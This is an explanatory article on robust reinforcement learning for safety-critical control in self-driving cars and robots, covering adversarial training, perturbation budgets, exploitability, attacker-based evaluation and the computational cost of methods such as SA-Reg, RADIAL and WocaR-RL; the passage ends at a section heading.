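# Robustness and computational cost in safety-critical control: self-driving and robotics

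## How a controller is trained against disturbances

Robust reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training controllers, such as the software that steers a car or keeps a walking robot upright, to keep working when conditions differ from those in training. One widely used method trains the controller and an adversary against each other in a simulator. The adversary is a second program whose only task is to disturb what the controller senses or does. The resulting controller usually tolerates disturbances better but takes longer to train. Because a failing car or robot can injure people, a good deal of extra computation may be justified, though not an unlimited amount. Anyone who trains such a controller therefore has to weigh each further gain in robustness against the computation it requires.

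### Training in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step, the controller receives the state, a list of numbers describing the situation, and outputs an action. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. The policy, usually a neural network, is the function that maps what the controller senses to an action. The return is the total reward a policy collects in one episode, which runs from the start of a trial to its end. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network's weights to increase the average return.

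*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a simple lane-keeping experiment. A car starts at 10 metres per second in the middle lane of a straight, empty three-lane road and has to stay in that lane or move to another. The state is the car's position, speed and orientation, and the action is an acceleration command and a steering command. The reward increases with speed and also depends on orientation, the two commands and the distance from the centre of the target lane. Driving off the road counts as a collision and ends the episode. Each episode lasts at most 10 seconds, or 200 steps of 0.05 seconds.

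Researchers measure training in such environment steps, which are the same on any machine, and in hours of computing, which depend on the hardware and include the time spent updating the networks. In the lane-keeping experiment, the undisturbed controller took 15,000 rounds of training with a batch size of 4,000, even though the road was empty. If the batch counts steps, as it usually does with this kind of algorithm, that makes 60 million steps, or more than 800 hours of simulated driving. Gathering that experience with an untrained network driving a real car would be slow and dangerous. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gives much the same reasons for training in simulators, but adds that a simulator's physics does not quite match the real world's, and a policy that does well in simulation often fails in reality.

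Dangerous episodes are rare in ordinary simulation, so a policy can achieve a high average return while handling them badly, even if the reward heavily penalizes failure. Training against an adversary makes these episodes common.

### What the adversary may disturb

A perturbation is a change to the controller's observations, its actions or the dynamics of its environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give an example of a perturbed observation in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. A car plans its route from GPS coordinates that are slightly wrong, and a policy that does not allow for the error drives it into a wall. The perturbation changes only the coordinates the policy receives, not the car's actual position.

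A perturbed action is one the machine does not carry out as commanded. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, distinguish abrupt disturbances from steady ones. In the abrupt kind, which resembles a sudden push, an adversary's action ā replaces the policy's action a with probability α. In the steady kind, which resembles a constant opposing force, the machine executes a blend of the two actions, (1 − α)a + αā. In the lane-keeping experiment, the adversary can change the acceleration and steering commands by up to 20% of their maximum.

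The dynamics are the rules by which one state leads to the next. Tessler and colleagues list traction, tyre pressure, vehicle mass and road conditions as factors that change a car's dynamics. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a two-legged walker that trains on carpet and then has to cross ice. Changes in dynamics are not sharply distinct from outside forces, since a robot that is heavier than its simulated model behaves as though something were pushing against it. Pinto and colleagues built their method on this observation, treating the mismatch between simulator and world as an extra force on the robot. This assumption is convenient, but simulation alone cannot confirm it.

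If the adversary could change a state without limit, the problem would become trivial, as Zhang and colleagues note. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, the largest perturbation that the adversary may apply at one step. For a true state s and a perturbed observation s̃ the condition is

‖s − s̃‖ ≤ ε,

and the same form serves for actions. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of length. A common choice is the maximum norm, which takes the largest change in any single component, so that every sensor reading may be off by up to ε at once. The number means little apart from the quantities it bounds, and budgets for different robots are not directly comparable.

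*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows how much harm an adversary can do with small changes to a robot's observations. One test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward, with ε set at 0.15. An ordinarily trained policy had an average return of 5,687. Random noise of the permitted size lowered it slightly, to 5,261. An adversary trained to do harm lowered it to −872 and made the robot move in the wrong direction, a failure that testing with random noise would not have revealed.

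The budget is one part of the threat model, the statement of what the adversary may perturb, by how much, and how the perturbation may vary over time. Most work leaves out the matter of time. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, object that an adversary may then send a hard wind to the south-east at one step and to the north-west at the next, which real wind does not do. They add a second bound, on how far the perturbation p may change between steps:

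‖pₜ − pₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ε̄.

Any two perturbations within the budget ε differ by at most 2ε, so the new bound ε̄ restricts the adversary only when it is below 2ε. In the experiments, ε̄ is usually a fifth of ε.

### The problem as a game

Let π stand for a policy, ν for an adversary, and J(π, ν) for the average return of π when ν perturbs it. Ordinary training seeks the highest return when nothing is disturbed, the policy's nominal performance. Robust training seeks

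max_π min_ν J(π, ν), with ν confined to the budget ε.

The inner minimum is the lowest return that any permitted adversary can force on a given policy. The outer maximum selects the policy whose lowest return is highest.

Such a problem is a two-player zero-sum game: whenever the controller receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. The controller's best response to ν is the policy that maximises J(π, ν), and the adversary's best response to π is the ν that minimises it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (π\*, ν\*) in which each side is a best response to the other, so that neither gains by deviating alone:

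J(π, ν\*) ≤ J(π\*, ν\*) ≤ J(π\*, ν) for every π and every ν.

The left-hand inequality means that no other policy does better against ν\*, and the right-hand one means that no other adversary does more harm to π\*. The middle term is the value of the game. Exploitability measures how much best-responding opponents gain over that value, and it is zero at an equilibrium.

A controller and its adversary may have no equilibrium unless they can randomise their choices. Suppose a robot must brace left or right as a push arrives from one side, scoring 1 if it braces on the correct side and 0 if it falls. If the robot always braces left, the adversary can push from the right, and the robot scores 0. If the adversary must choose first, the robot scores 1. The max-min value is therefore 0 and the min-max value is 1, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If both sides toss a coin, the average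 score is one half and neither can improve on it alone, which makes this an equilibrium. Tessler and colleagues prove that real control problems with blended actions can also require a randomised policy, although the sudden-push version always has an optimal policy without randomness. Zhang and colleagues (2020) show that when observations are perturbed, there may be no policy, randomised or not, that is best from every state, at least among policies that use only the current observation.

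Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, raise a more general doubt about the equilibrium. When both players are neural networks, the max-min and min-max values may differ, so it matters who moves first. In practice the controller moves first, because engineers fix the policy before the world disturbs it. This is a reason not to model the players as moving simultaneously, but it is not an objection to the max-min objective, in which the controller already moves first.

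Several groups also object that training against an unrestrained adversary works poorly. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. If the adversary can fully corrupt the observations while the machine is on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible, however long the training. The policy should learn to take a detour if one exists, but if the bridge is the only route, it learns nothing useful because no behaviour earns a better return than any other. The policy also learns nothing from perturbations that are too weak. A related problem arose in the lane-keeping experiment, where the zero-sum adversary applied the maximum disturbance nearly all the time and the controller overfitted to it.

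The proposed remedies all limit the adversary. Schott and colleagues adjust its strength from state to state so that the controller can still achieve a chosen fraction of the gap between the worst-case and undisturbed returns. Huang and colleagues reward the adversary for creating situations that defeat the current controller but that a separately trained one can still solve. The lane-keeping adversary receives a bonus for keeping its disturbances small. With any of these changes, the adversary no longer represents the pure worst case, so the controller's return against it is no longer a lower bound on its return against a hostile opponent.

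### Why the worst case is expensive to find

H-infinity control, a branch of control theory, has long treated nature as an opponent by designing for the worst bounded disturbance. Morimoto and Doya brought this idea into reinforcement learning in 2005. Pinto and colleagues introduced the learned-adversary approach that most later work builds on, making both players neural networks. The controller moved a simulated body, and the adversary pushed it at set points, such as both feet of the walker. Their algorithm alternates between training the controller for some number of updates with the adversary fixed and training the adversary with the controller fixed. When they changed the body's mass or the ground's friction after training, the controllers trained this way generally kept more of their return than ordinarily trained ones. The results are good evidence of robustness to changes in mass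 and friction in one simulator, but the method doesn't guarantee robustness there or in other conditions.

The adversary has to keep training because a controller that faces a fixed opponent can overfit to it. This continued training is also what makes the approach computationally demanding, as Zhang and colleagues (2021) make clear. When the policy is fixed, it becomes part of the adversary's environment. The adversary receives the true state, its action is a perturbation, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. Finding the worst disturbance is therefore a complete reinforcement learning problem, with its own network and episodes. Once the controller improves, the worst disturbance may change, so the search has to resume. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this mutual dependence effectively doubles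 the experience needed for training. Its method avoids the additional environment steps by deriving the adversary from the controller's estimates of future return, which moves the work from the simulator to the network updates.

Even with twice the experience, training an adversary is only an approximate search for the worst disturbance. Liang and colleagues found that, against one earlier robust method, the trained adversary did more damage when the disturbance bound ε̄ was tight than when it was loose. The loose bound permits every disturbance that the tight bound does, so the search under the loose bound must have missed the worst case.

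Training against an adversary can also produce a weak controller. On Ant, the plain form of Zhang and colleagues' alternating training raised the return under the strongest attack from −872 to 33, at which the robot barely walks. Giving the policy a memory of past observations raised the return to 716. Adding a penalty on policies whose actions change sharply when the observation changes slightly raised it to 3,765, with a nominal performance of 5,359 against the ordinary policy's 5,687. A similar penalty without a trained adversary reached 2,511 under attack, with a nominal performance of 4,292. Training against the adversary therefore accounted for part of the gain, but on this robot it worked well only in combination with other methods.

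The alternation also has no obvious stopping point. Pinto and colleagues' algorithm repeats it until convergence, but in their experiments they ran 500 rounds on most tasks and 100 on the easiest, the same numbers they used for ordinary training.

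## Measuring robustness and exploitability

Training for a fixed number of rounds does not show how robust a controller has become. The average return during training is also a poor guide, because it rises both when the controller improves and when the adversary gets worse. Researchers instead measure a policy's nominal return, worst-case return, conditional value at risk (CVaR) or exploitability. Two controllers can rank differently under these measures, so whether a change counts as an improvement can depend on which one is used.

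### Nominal and worst-case return

A policy's nominal return is its nominal performance. Its worst-case return, written W(π), is the inner minimum of the robust training objective, the return under the most harmful permitted adversary:

W(π) = min_ν J(π, ν).

The disturbance budget always allows for no disturbance, so the worst-case return never exceeds the nominal return. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studies the difference between the two and shows that three established training methods can be understood as lowering an upper bound on it. However, a policy can have a small difference and still perform poorly. A robot that lies on the floor regardless of its sensor readings has a difference of zero, because no disturbance makes it do worse. The paper therefore proposes training policies to maximise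 the nominal return while keeping the worst-case return above a chosen minimum.

A worst-case return means little unless the attack budget is also reported. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) attacked a robustly trained policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with one type of attack at three budgets. The lowest return fell from 803 at ε = 0.05 to 410 at ε = 0.075 and 107 at ε = 0.1.

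### What each side's best response earns

Neither return shows how much better a controller could become. For that, researchers compare it with an equilibrium. Take a controller π and an adversary ν, and let each side in turn switch to its best response while the other stays as it is. Exploitability is the sum of what the two best responses earn, with a minus sign because the adversary receives the negative of the return:

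E(π, ν) = max_π′ J(π′, ν) − min_ν′ J(π, ν′).

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues start from each player's incentive to deviate, which is how much its best response would improve on its current strategy. The controller's incentive is max_π′ J(π′, ν) − J(π, ν), and the adversary's is J(π, ν) − min_ν′ J(π, ν′). The current return J(π, ν) cancels when the two are added, leaving max_π′ J(π′, ν) − min_ν′ J(π, ν′). Timbers and colleagues call this sum NashConv and divide it by the number of players to get exploitability, while Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, use both names for the undivided sum. Published exploitability figures for the same pair of strategies can therefore differ by a factor of two.

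Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, which makes it a better sign of progress than the return. Martin and Sandholm describe a game in which one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and the first receives xy from the second. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players keep adjusting their numbers in whatever direction helps them at that moment, they circle this point forever. The return xy passes through its equilibrium value of zero four times in each circuit, although the players never get closer to the equilibrium. If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, the exploitability is |x| + |y|, which stays well above zero throughout.

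Exploitability can also be split at the value of the game, v\*:

E(π, ν) = [v\* − W(π)] + [max_π′ J(π′, ν) − v\*].

The first bracket is the controller's gap, which is how far the return this controller can guarantee falls below the best guarantee any controller could offer. The second bracket is the adversary's gap, which is the amount by which a well-chosen controller could beat v\* against this adversary.

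Only the controller's gap matters once the controller is in use. The training adversary is gone, and the wind or an attacker may do anything the threat model allows, so the average return can fall as low as W(π), whichever adversary the controller trained against. A large gap for the adversary means the training opponent was weak, which matters during training because the controller can overfit to it.

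Exploitability E, the sum of the controller's gap and the adversary's gap, is still useful because engineers can compute it without v\*, which nobody knows for a realistic control problem. The adversary's gap cannot be negative, so the controller's gap is at most E. A small E therefore guarantees a good controller, but a large E may be due to the adversary alone. Engineers don't need E to choose between two finished controllers. They can compare the controllers' worst-case returns, which differ by the same amount as their gaps because v\* cancels.

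### Two steering controllers in the wind

Suppose an engineer has two steering controllers, A and B, and the adversary can send either steady wind or gusts. The table gives the average return for each combination, and the guaranteed return and gap for each choice of controller.

| Controller | Steady wind | Gusts | Guaranteed return | Controller's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
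| B alone | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Even mix of A and B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A one third of the time, B two thirds | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If steady wind is the normal condition, A has a much higher nominal return than B. If half of all trips are gusty, both controllers have an average return of 6. B has the higher worst-case return.

The last row is the controller's half of the equilibrium. If the car uses A with probability p, it earns 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p in steady wind and 2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p in gusts. The adversary will send whichever wind gives the lower figure, so the best p makes the two equal, which happens at p = 1/3, where both are 6. An adversary that sends steady wind half the time holds A and B to 6 each, so 6 is the value of the game.

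If the adversary sends steady wind 75% of the time, A earns 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 and B earns 5. The controller's best response is A, which earns 2 more than the value of the game, so the adversary's gap is 2. Pairing this adversary with the even mix gives an exploitability of 8 − 5 = 3. The controller's gap accounts for only 1 of the 3, and replacing the adversary with an optimal one would remove the other 2 without changing the controller.

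Pairing the same adversary with A alone shows why the split at v\* is more useful than the split by incentives. Exploitability is 8 − 2 = 6. A is already the best response to this adversary, so the controller's incentive to deviate is zero. The adversary's incentive is the full 6, because it could cut the return from 8 to 2 by sending only gusts. An engineer who checked only whether the controller could improve against its current opponent would stop here, even though the controller's gap is 4.

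### What it means to deploy a mixture

A mixture assigns a probability to each of several policies, but a car can carry out only one steering command at a time. The most direct way to deploy a mixture is to draw a controller at random before each trip and use it for the whole trip. The guaranteed return of 6 is then an average over many trips. On any gusty trip, the car has a one-in-three chance of running A and getting a return of 2, whereas B alone always gives at least 4. If a return of 2 means that the car has left its lane, the car leaves its lane on a third of gusty trips under the mixture, which has a gap of zero, and on none under B, which has a gap of 2.

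The guarantee also requires the adversary to choose the wind without knowing which controller the car has drawn. Real wind doesn't depend on the draw, but a person tampering with the sensors might identify the controller by watching the car steer, and then use gusts against A and steady wind against B. The average return would fall to (1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × 4, or about 3.3, which is less than B guarantees by itself.

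Secrecy doesn't help against weather, and mixing A and B only hedges against uncertainty about how often gusts occur. If records show gusts on 10% of trips, A averages 9.2 and B averages 4.4, so an engineer who cared only about the average would always use A.

Blending the controllers' commands is not a substitute for drawing one controller at random. A car that adds a third of A's steering command to two thirds of B's is running a new controller, whose return is not in the table. If A passes an obstacle on the left and B passes it on the right, the blended command may steer the car straight at it. Drawing again at every time step has a similar drawback, because the car may switch controllers halfway through a manoeuvre.

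This problem arises in practice because Liang and colleagues' training algorithm returns probabilities over a set of policies rather than a single network. An engineer who wants one network can take the policy with the highest worst-case return, which is B in the wind example. The relevant gap is then B's gap of 2, not the mixture's gap of zero.

### Why a learned attacker gives only a lower bound

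In the wind example, finding a best response means comparing two numbers, but for a real controller the adversary chooses from a continuous range of perturbations at each of hundreds of steps. Martin and Sandholm note that exact best responses can be intractable to compute in general games, and that reducing a continuous range to a finite list of options makes the solution worse. They also point out that a small change in one player's strategy can abruptly change the other's best response. In the wind example, the worst weather switches from steady wind to gusts once the mixture uses A more than a third of the time. An attacker that was a best response to a controller may therefore no longer be one after the controller is updated.

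Researchers therefore train an attacker and measure the damage it does. Call this attacker ν̂. The minimum over all permitted adversaries cannot be higher than the result for one of them, so

W(π) ≤ J(π, ν̂), and therefore v\* − J(π, ν̂) ≤ v\* − W(π).

An attack that falls short of a best response makes the controller's guaranteed return look too high and its gap too small. Timbers and colleagues note that approximate best responses give a lower bound on exploitability as a whole, which equals the true value only when the responses are exact. If the learned responses on both sides are poor enough, the estimate can be negative. An estimate near zero can mean either that the pair is close to equilibrium or that the search for best responses failed, so a training run that stops at a low estimate may stop too early.

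Martin and Sandholm try to keep the approximate responses up to date as the strategies change. One of their methods trains a network that takes the current strategies as input and outputs a response for each player. The other keeps ten candidate responses per player and uses the best. Taking the best of several tightens the bound on exploitability, but it is still a lower bound.

Researchers can check how loose the bound is only in games where the exact best response is known. Timbers and colleagues did this with an attacker called ISMCTS-BR, which has full access to the opponent's policy and combines a search through future moves with a neural network that estimates how good each position is. Depending on the game, the attacker achieved 90% to 100% of the exact best response's result against an opponent that plays at random. The share was mostly above 90% against very simple poker policies,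 but only 77% against a policy that always raises in no-limit poker. The 77% is probably too low, because the exact value is unknown in that case and the comparison uses an upper limit instead.

Local best response, an older attacker, searches only a short way ahead and then relies on a rule of thumb. The random policy in limit poker has an exact exploitability of 8,800, in thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand. ISMCTS-BR's estimate was 7,960, while the weaker local best response's was 5,690, about a third below the exact value. The estimate also depends on the attacker's settings. Timbers and colleagues cite earlier results in which local best response's estimates for a single fixed policy ranged from 496 to 3,763, depending on which bets it could consider.

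Those tests used easily exploited opponents in games with discrete moves. ISMCTS-BR also exploited strong agents that search ahead, including some based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, so an agent that regularly beats ordinary opponents may still have an exploitable weakness. For a walking robot or a car, there is usually no exact answer to compare with, and a learned attacker's result alone is not enough to tell whether it found nearly all of the possible damage or only half of it.

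A limit from the other side would be more useful for safety, since it would cover every permitted adversary, including those that nobody has trained. In their paper on regularization, Andam and colleagues correct an earlier limit of this kind and prove that

nominal return − worst-case return ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² × D.

Here R is the largest absolute value of the reward for one step. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of a reward k steps ahead to γᵏ. D measures how much the worst attack changes the policy's choice of action, averaged over the states the policy visits. It ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for a completely different choice. Software can calculate an upper limit on D by bounding the network's output over all permitted perturbations.

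The limit is valid but very loose. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, it equals 20,000 × R × D. Discounted returns can never differ by more than 200R, so the limit is informative only when D is below 0.01, meaning the worst attack barely changes what the policy does. Robustness figures for simulated robots therefore mostly come from learned attackers and depend on how good those attackers are.

### Averaging over the worst attackers

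To estimate a controller's worst-case return, evaluators can train many attackers and take the lowest return the controller gets against any of them. This is the best available estimate, though it is still optimistic. The mean return is much less informative because many attackers fail to learn anything harmful and pull it up.

CVaR is a compromise between the lowest return and the mean. It is the average return over the worst given percentage of attacks. If N attackers leave the policy with returns R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ … ≤ R_N, then

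CVaR_α = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k, where k is αN rounded up.

Averaging over the fraction α of attackers that produce the lowest returns gives the lowest return when α is very small and the overall mean when α = 1. The choice of α can change which policy scores higher. Suppose that, against 100 attackers, policy C returns 2 against one and 8 against the other 99, while policy D returns 4 against ten and 8 against the other 90. D scores higher at α = 0.01 (4 to 2), but C scores higher at α = 0.1 (7.4 to 4).

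Andam and colleagues tested five policies against 432 attackers. Only one policy avoided a catastrophic return against every attacker, and both the mean and the median ranked it below a policy that did well overall but collapsed under some attacks. The researchers recommend a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against a broad range of attacks also matters.

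The percentage is a share of a list of attackers that researchers drew up, not the probability of meeting such an attack on the road. If they doubled the list by adding useless attackers, the worst 2% of the new list would be the worst 4% of the old one. This group would include milder attacks that the old 2% left out, so the policy's CVaR would rise although the policy had not changed. CVaR values are therefore comparable only when they come from the same list of attackers. Adding useless attackers would not change the lowest return.

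### An evaluation with 2,328 attackers

A learned attacker's strength depends heavily on its hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that researchers fix before training. Andam and colleagues tested whether settings that work against one defence also work against others. They trained policies with six defences and attacked each with 432 PA-AD attackers, one for every combination in a grid of settings. A PA-AD attacker chooses a target action for the controller, and a separate calculation finds the perturbation that pushes the controller towards that action.

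For each defence, they listed the most damaging 5% of the 432 attacker settings, about 22, and compared each pair of lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was low, and settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence often produced weak ones against another. Researchers who tune their attackers on an established defence and then reuse the settings on their own new method are therefore likely to overestimate the new method's robustness.

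The main comparison used 2,328 learned attackers per defence: 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust SARSA. SA-RL attackers choose the false observation directly, as in the alternating training of Zhang and colleagues (2021). Robust SARSA attackers learn to estimate how much return will follow each action and use the estimate to find harmful observations. Earlier work typically used between 30 and 200 attackers. The paper estimates a smaller increase than these totals suggest, 6 to 14 times as many configurations, probably because it compares each type of attack separately.

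Testing a policy against only one type of attack can overstate its robustness. A Walker2d policy trained against a PA-AD adversary had a return of 4,701 under the strongest SA-RL attacker and 3,737 under the strongest PA-AD attacker, but only 1,624 under a Robust SARSA attacker. A study that used only SA-RL would have reported almost three times the lowest return found across the three types of attack.

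The ranking of defences also changed with the CVaR level. The paper's own training method, Advis, estimates worst-case returns from ordinary training data. On Walker2d, Advis did better than a penalty on sharply changing actions when the average covered at most the worst 2% of attackers (about 47), but the penalty did better at higher levels, up to 10%, the highest level compared. On the other two robots in the main comparison, Advis led at every level from 1% to 10%.

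Andam and colleagues chose the training settings for each defence using the full set of attackers, then reported results against the same attackers. This favours settings that did well partly by luck, and a method benefits more when more combinations of settings are tried. The search covered at least 90 combinations for Advis and at most 72 for the penalty. A larger set of attackers used the same way would not fix this problem. It doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, but testing against new attackers would have been fairer.

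Evaluating the six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours for each simulated robot, more than five days on a machine with 64 processor cores. That excludes the search for good training settings and the evaluations used to choose among them. On average each attacker took about 36 minutes. Most of the attackers trained for 2 million steps, the same number as the policies they attacked, so testing one defence required more than 4 billion simulated steps of attacker training. The policies were small, with two layers of 64 neurons each. Larger networks and more detailed simulators would increase the computation needed for each attacker. Search-based attackers need even more computation. Each of Timbers and colleagues' experiments required about 132 of Google's specialised machine-learning chips.

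Testing randomly chosen attack settings instead of a full grid could save computation. Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings for Robust SARSA against one of the defences. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the full grid did, but the results approached the grid's as the number of settings increased. A few dozen random attackers may therefore be enough to reject a weak controller during development. The experiment covered only one type of attack and one defence, so it does not justify relying on random search for the final test.

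### When a small gain is an artefact

A controller's measured worst-case return is its true worst-case return plus a shortfall, the further damage that the attackers failed to find. A measured gain is therefore the true gain plus the change in the shortfall. Suppose an extra week of training raises the measured worst-case return by 100. If the shortfall also grew by 100, the true worst case did not improve. A change of that size is plausible, since the SA-RL attackers in the Walker2d case had a shortfall of at least 3,077.

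Attackers may do worse against the new controller only because their settings suited the old one. The new controller's response to small input changes may also give the attacker's learning algorithm little useful signal, even though harmful perturbations exist.

Programming errors can also weaken a search for harmful perturbations. Andam and colleagues found one in the published code for the penalty on sharply changing actions, which most later projects had built on. During training, this code searches for the perturbation that changes the policy's action most. The search starts from the unperturbed observation, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to move away. The error made the steps very small early in training, so the search had difficulty leaving its starting point. Policies trained with this code therefore faced weaker perturbations than their designers intended.

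Liang and colleagues train new adversaries from scratch against each finished policy, which partly guards against overestimating its robustness. They also train every policy ten times from different random starting points and report the one with median robustness, so that a single lucky run isn't mistaken for an improvement. An engineer can repeat the comparison with more attackers and more types of attack. If a gain shrinks as the attacks get stronger, it probably appeared because the original attacks were too weak.

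Even a real gain in return may not mean the machine is safer, because return combines everything in the reward, such as speed, smoothness and staying upright, into one number. Suppose a car earns 100 for a normal trip and 0 for a crash. An average of 95 may mean that it crashes on one trip in twenty, or that it never crashes but drives slowly enough to earn 95 every time. An increase from 95 to 96 could come from fewer crashes or from faster driving.

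How researchers average episodes can hide failures completely. Andam and colleagues run each attack for 1,000 episodes and report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. This makes the figures less sensitive to outliers, but in safety work the low outliers are the failures. A robot that fell in 200 of the 1,000 episodes could receive the same score as one that never fell.

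To estimate a crash rate, engineers have to count crashes over many episodes. If a controller completes 1,000 independent episodes without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. For a car, that would be roughly one failure in every 330 trips. The estimate would hold only for the attack used in the test.

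## What robust training costs, method by method

Training a policy to withstand false observations takes longer than ordinary training because it also involves working out how much harm a perturbation could do. Some methods calculate this from the policy network at every update, some train an extra network to predict it, and others train an adversary to find it by trial and error. In published comparisons, the slowest methods are often not the most robust.

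### One ordinary update

Most of the methods below add something to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each round of PPO starts by running the current policy in the simulator for a set number of steps. For each recorded action, PPO then estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy usually does from that state. A second network, the value network, estimates how well the policy usually does.

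PPO goes through the recorded steps several times in small batches and makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. Let r be the current probability of a recorded action divided by its probability when the policy took it. PPO minimises the average of

−min(r × A, clip(r) × A),

where clip(r) keeps r in a narrow band around 1, so that one round cannot change the policy too much. The value network learns from the same batches.

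Training time divides into running the simulator and updating the networks. Andam and colleagues timed both over 2 million steps on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. PPO took 1.18 in total, 0.25 for the simulator and 0.92 for the updates. The unit is almost certainly hours, since a PPO run of the same length on Walker2d took 0.80 hours in *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The ratios between methods do not depend on the unit.

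### A penalty computed at each update

SA-Reg is the penalty on sharply changing actions that earlier sections mentioned. The policy outputs a mean μᵢ for each component of the action, such as the torque at one joint, and varies the action randomly around it with standard deviation σᵢ. For a recorded state s, the penalty is the largest value over all permitted observations s̃ of

½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(s̃) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ².

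The update minimises PPO's loss plus κ times the average penalty. A larger κ makes the policy less sensitive to its observations but usually lowers its nominal performance somewhat.

Finding the worst s̃ takes most of the additional time. One technique, convex relaxation, passes the whole range of permitted observations through the network layer by layer and computes a lower and an upper limit for each output. Suppose a joint's mean torque is 0.2, with limits of −0.1 and 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The lower limit is farther from the mean, at a distance of 0.3, so the penalty is ½ × 0.3² / 0.5² = 0.18. No permitted observation can produce a larger penalty, but the true maximum may be smaller because the computed limits can be wider than the true range.

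The alternative, searching for a harmful observation by following the gradient, gives too low a figure when the search fails. Andam and colleagues tracked both figures during training and found a very large gap between them. One step of another search method, power iteration, gave a better estimate than ten steps of the noisy gradient search in the original SA-Reg code. Some of the computation in older implementations was therefore avoidable.

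The developers of SA-Reg published training times in 2020. Their hardware is out of date, so the ratios are more useful than the hours.

| Task and base algorithm | Ordinary training | SA-Reg, gradient search | SA-Reg, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, DDPG | 6.08 h | 8.16 h | 7.70 h |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.57 h | 1.17 h | 1.38 h |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4.63 h | 11.0 h | 20.3 h |
| Freeway, DQN | 14.9 h | 44.7 h | 57.7 h |

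Hopper is a one-legged robot and Freeway is an Atari game. DDPG and DQN are reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG for continuous actions and DQN for discrete ones. The penalty multiplied training time by about 1.3 on Ant and by as much as 4.4 on Humanoid, so no single multiplier applies to every task.

The same developers counted how often two of the robots stayed upright over 50 episodes. With ordinary training, Ant stayed upright in 56% of undisturbed episodes and in none under attack. With SA-Reg, it stayed upright in every episode of both kinds, and training took roughly a third longer. However, 50 episodes without a fall are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. On Humanoid, SA-Reg raised the share of episodes without a fall from 2% to 68% when undisturbed and from 0% to 34% under attack. Since the ordinary Humanoid policy almost always fell even when undisturbed, much of that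 gain may simply be better walking.

SA-Reg penalises every change in the action, including harmless ones. RADIAL uses the same kind of limits but also takes into account whether the recorded action was a good one. If the action's advantage is positive, RADIAL uses the lowest probability that the limits allow for it under a perturbation, and if the advantage is negative, the highest. It then computes PPO's loss with these worst-case probabilities and adds the result to the ordinary loss. In the torque example, suppose the robot applied a torque of 0.3. If that worked well, RADIAL computes the worst-case loss with the mean at −0.1, the limit farther from 0.3. If it worked badly, RADIAL uses a mean of 0.3, which makes that torque as likely as possible.

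On HalfCheetah, SA-Reg took 2.19 hours, including 0.60 hours to compute the limits, and RADIAL took 2.40 hours, including 0.67. Neither method needs extra simulator steps, but both treat each state separately and ignore how perturbations at successive steps add up.

### A network that predicts the worst case

WocaR-RL, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, deals with this by training an extra network. The network's output, Q(s, a), is a prediction of the return after action a in state s if the worst permitted perturbations follow. Its training target is

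reward + γ × min Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and a′ ranges over the actions that a permitted perturbation could induce there. Applied repeatedly, this target carries the effect of a future mistake back to the steps that led to it.

In each round, WocaR-RL first collects ordinary experience. It then computes limits on the policy's actions, uses 50 gradient steps to search within them for the action with the lowest predicted return, Q, and moves the network's prediction towards the resulting target. During the policy update, it adds a multiple of Q to each advantage, which favours actions that remain good under attack. It also applies the SA-Reg penalty, weighting each state by the value network's estimate minus the lowest Q for any action. This weight is large where one wrong action would be disastrous, such as at the edge of a drop. Computing it requires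 another search.

WocaR-RL took 2.49 hours to train on HalfCheetah. Updates took 2.10 of those hours, more than twice as long as PPO's updates, and computing the limits took only 0.01 hours. Most of the extra time therefore presumably went into the searches and the additional network. WocaR-RL also depends on that network being accurate. If the network overestimates an action's worst-case return, the policy learns to prefer a vulnerable action.

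### A second agent trained in alternation

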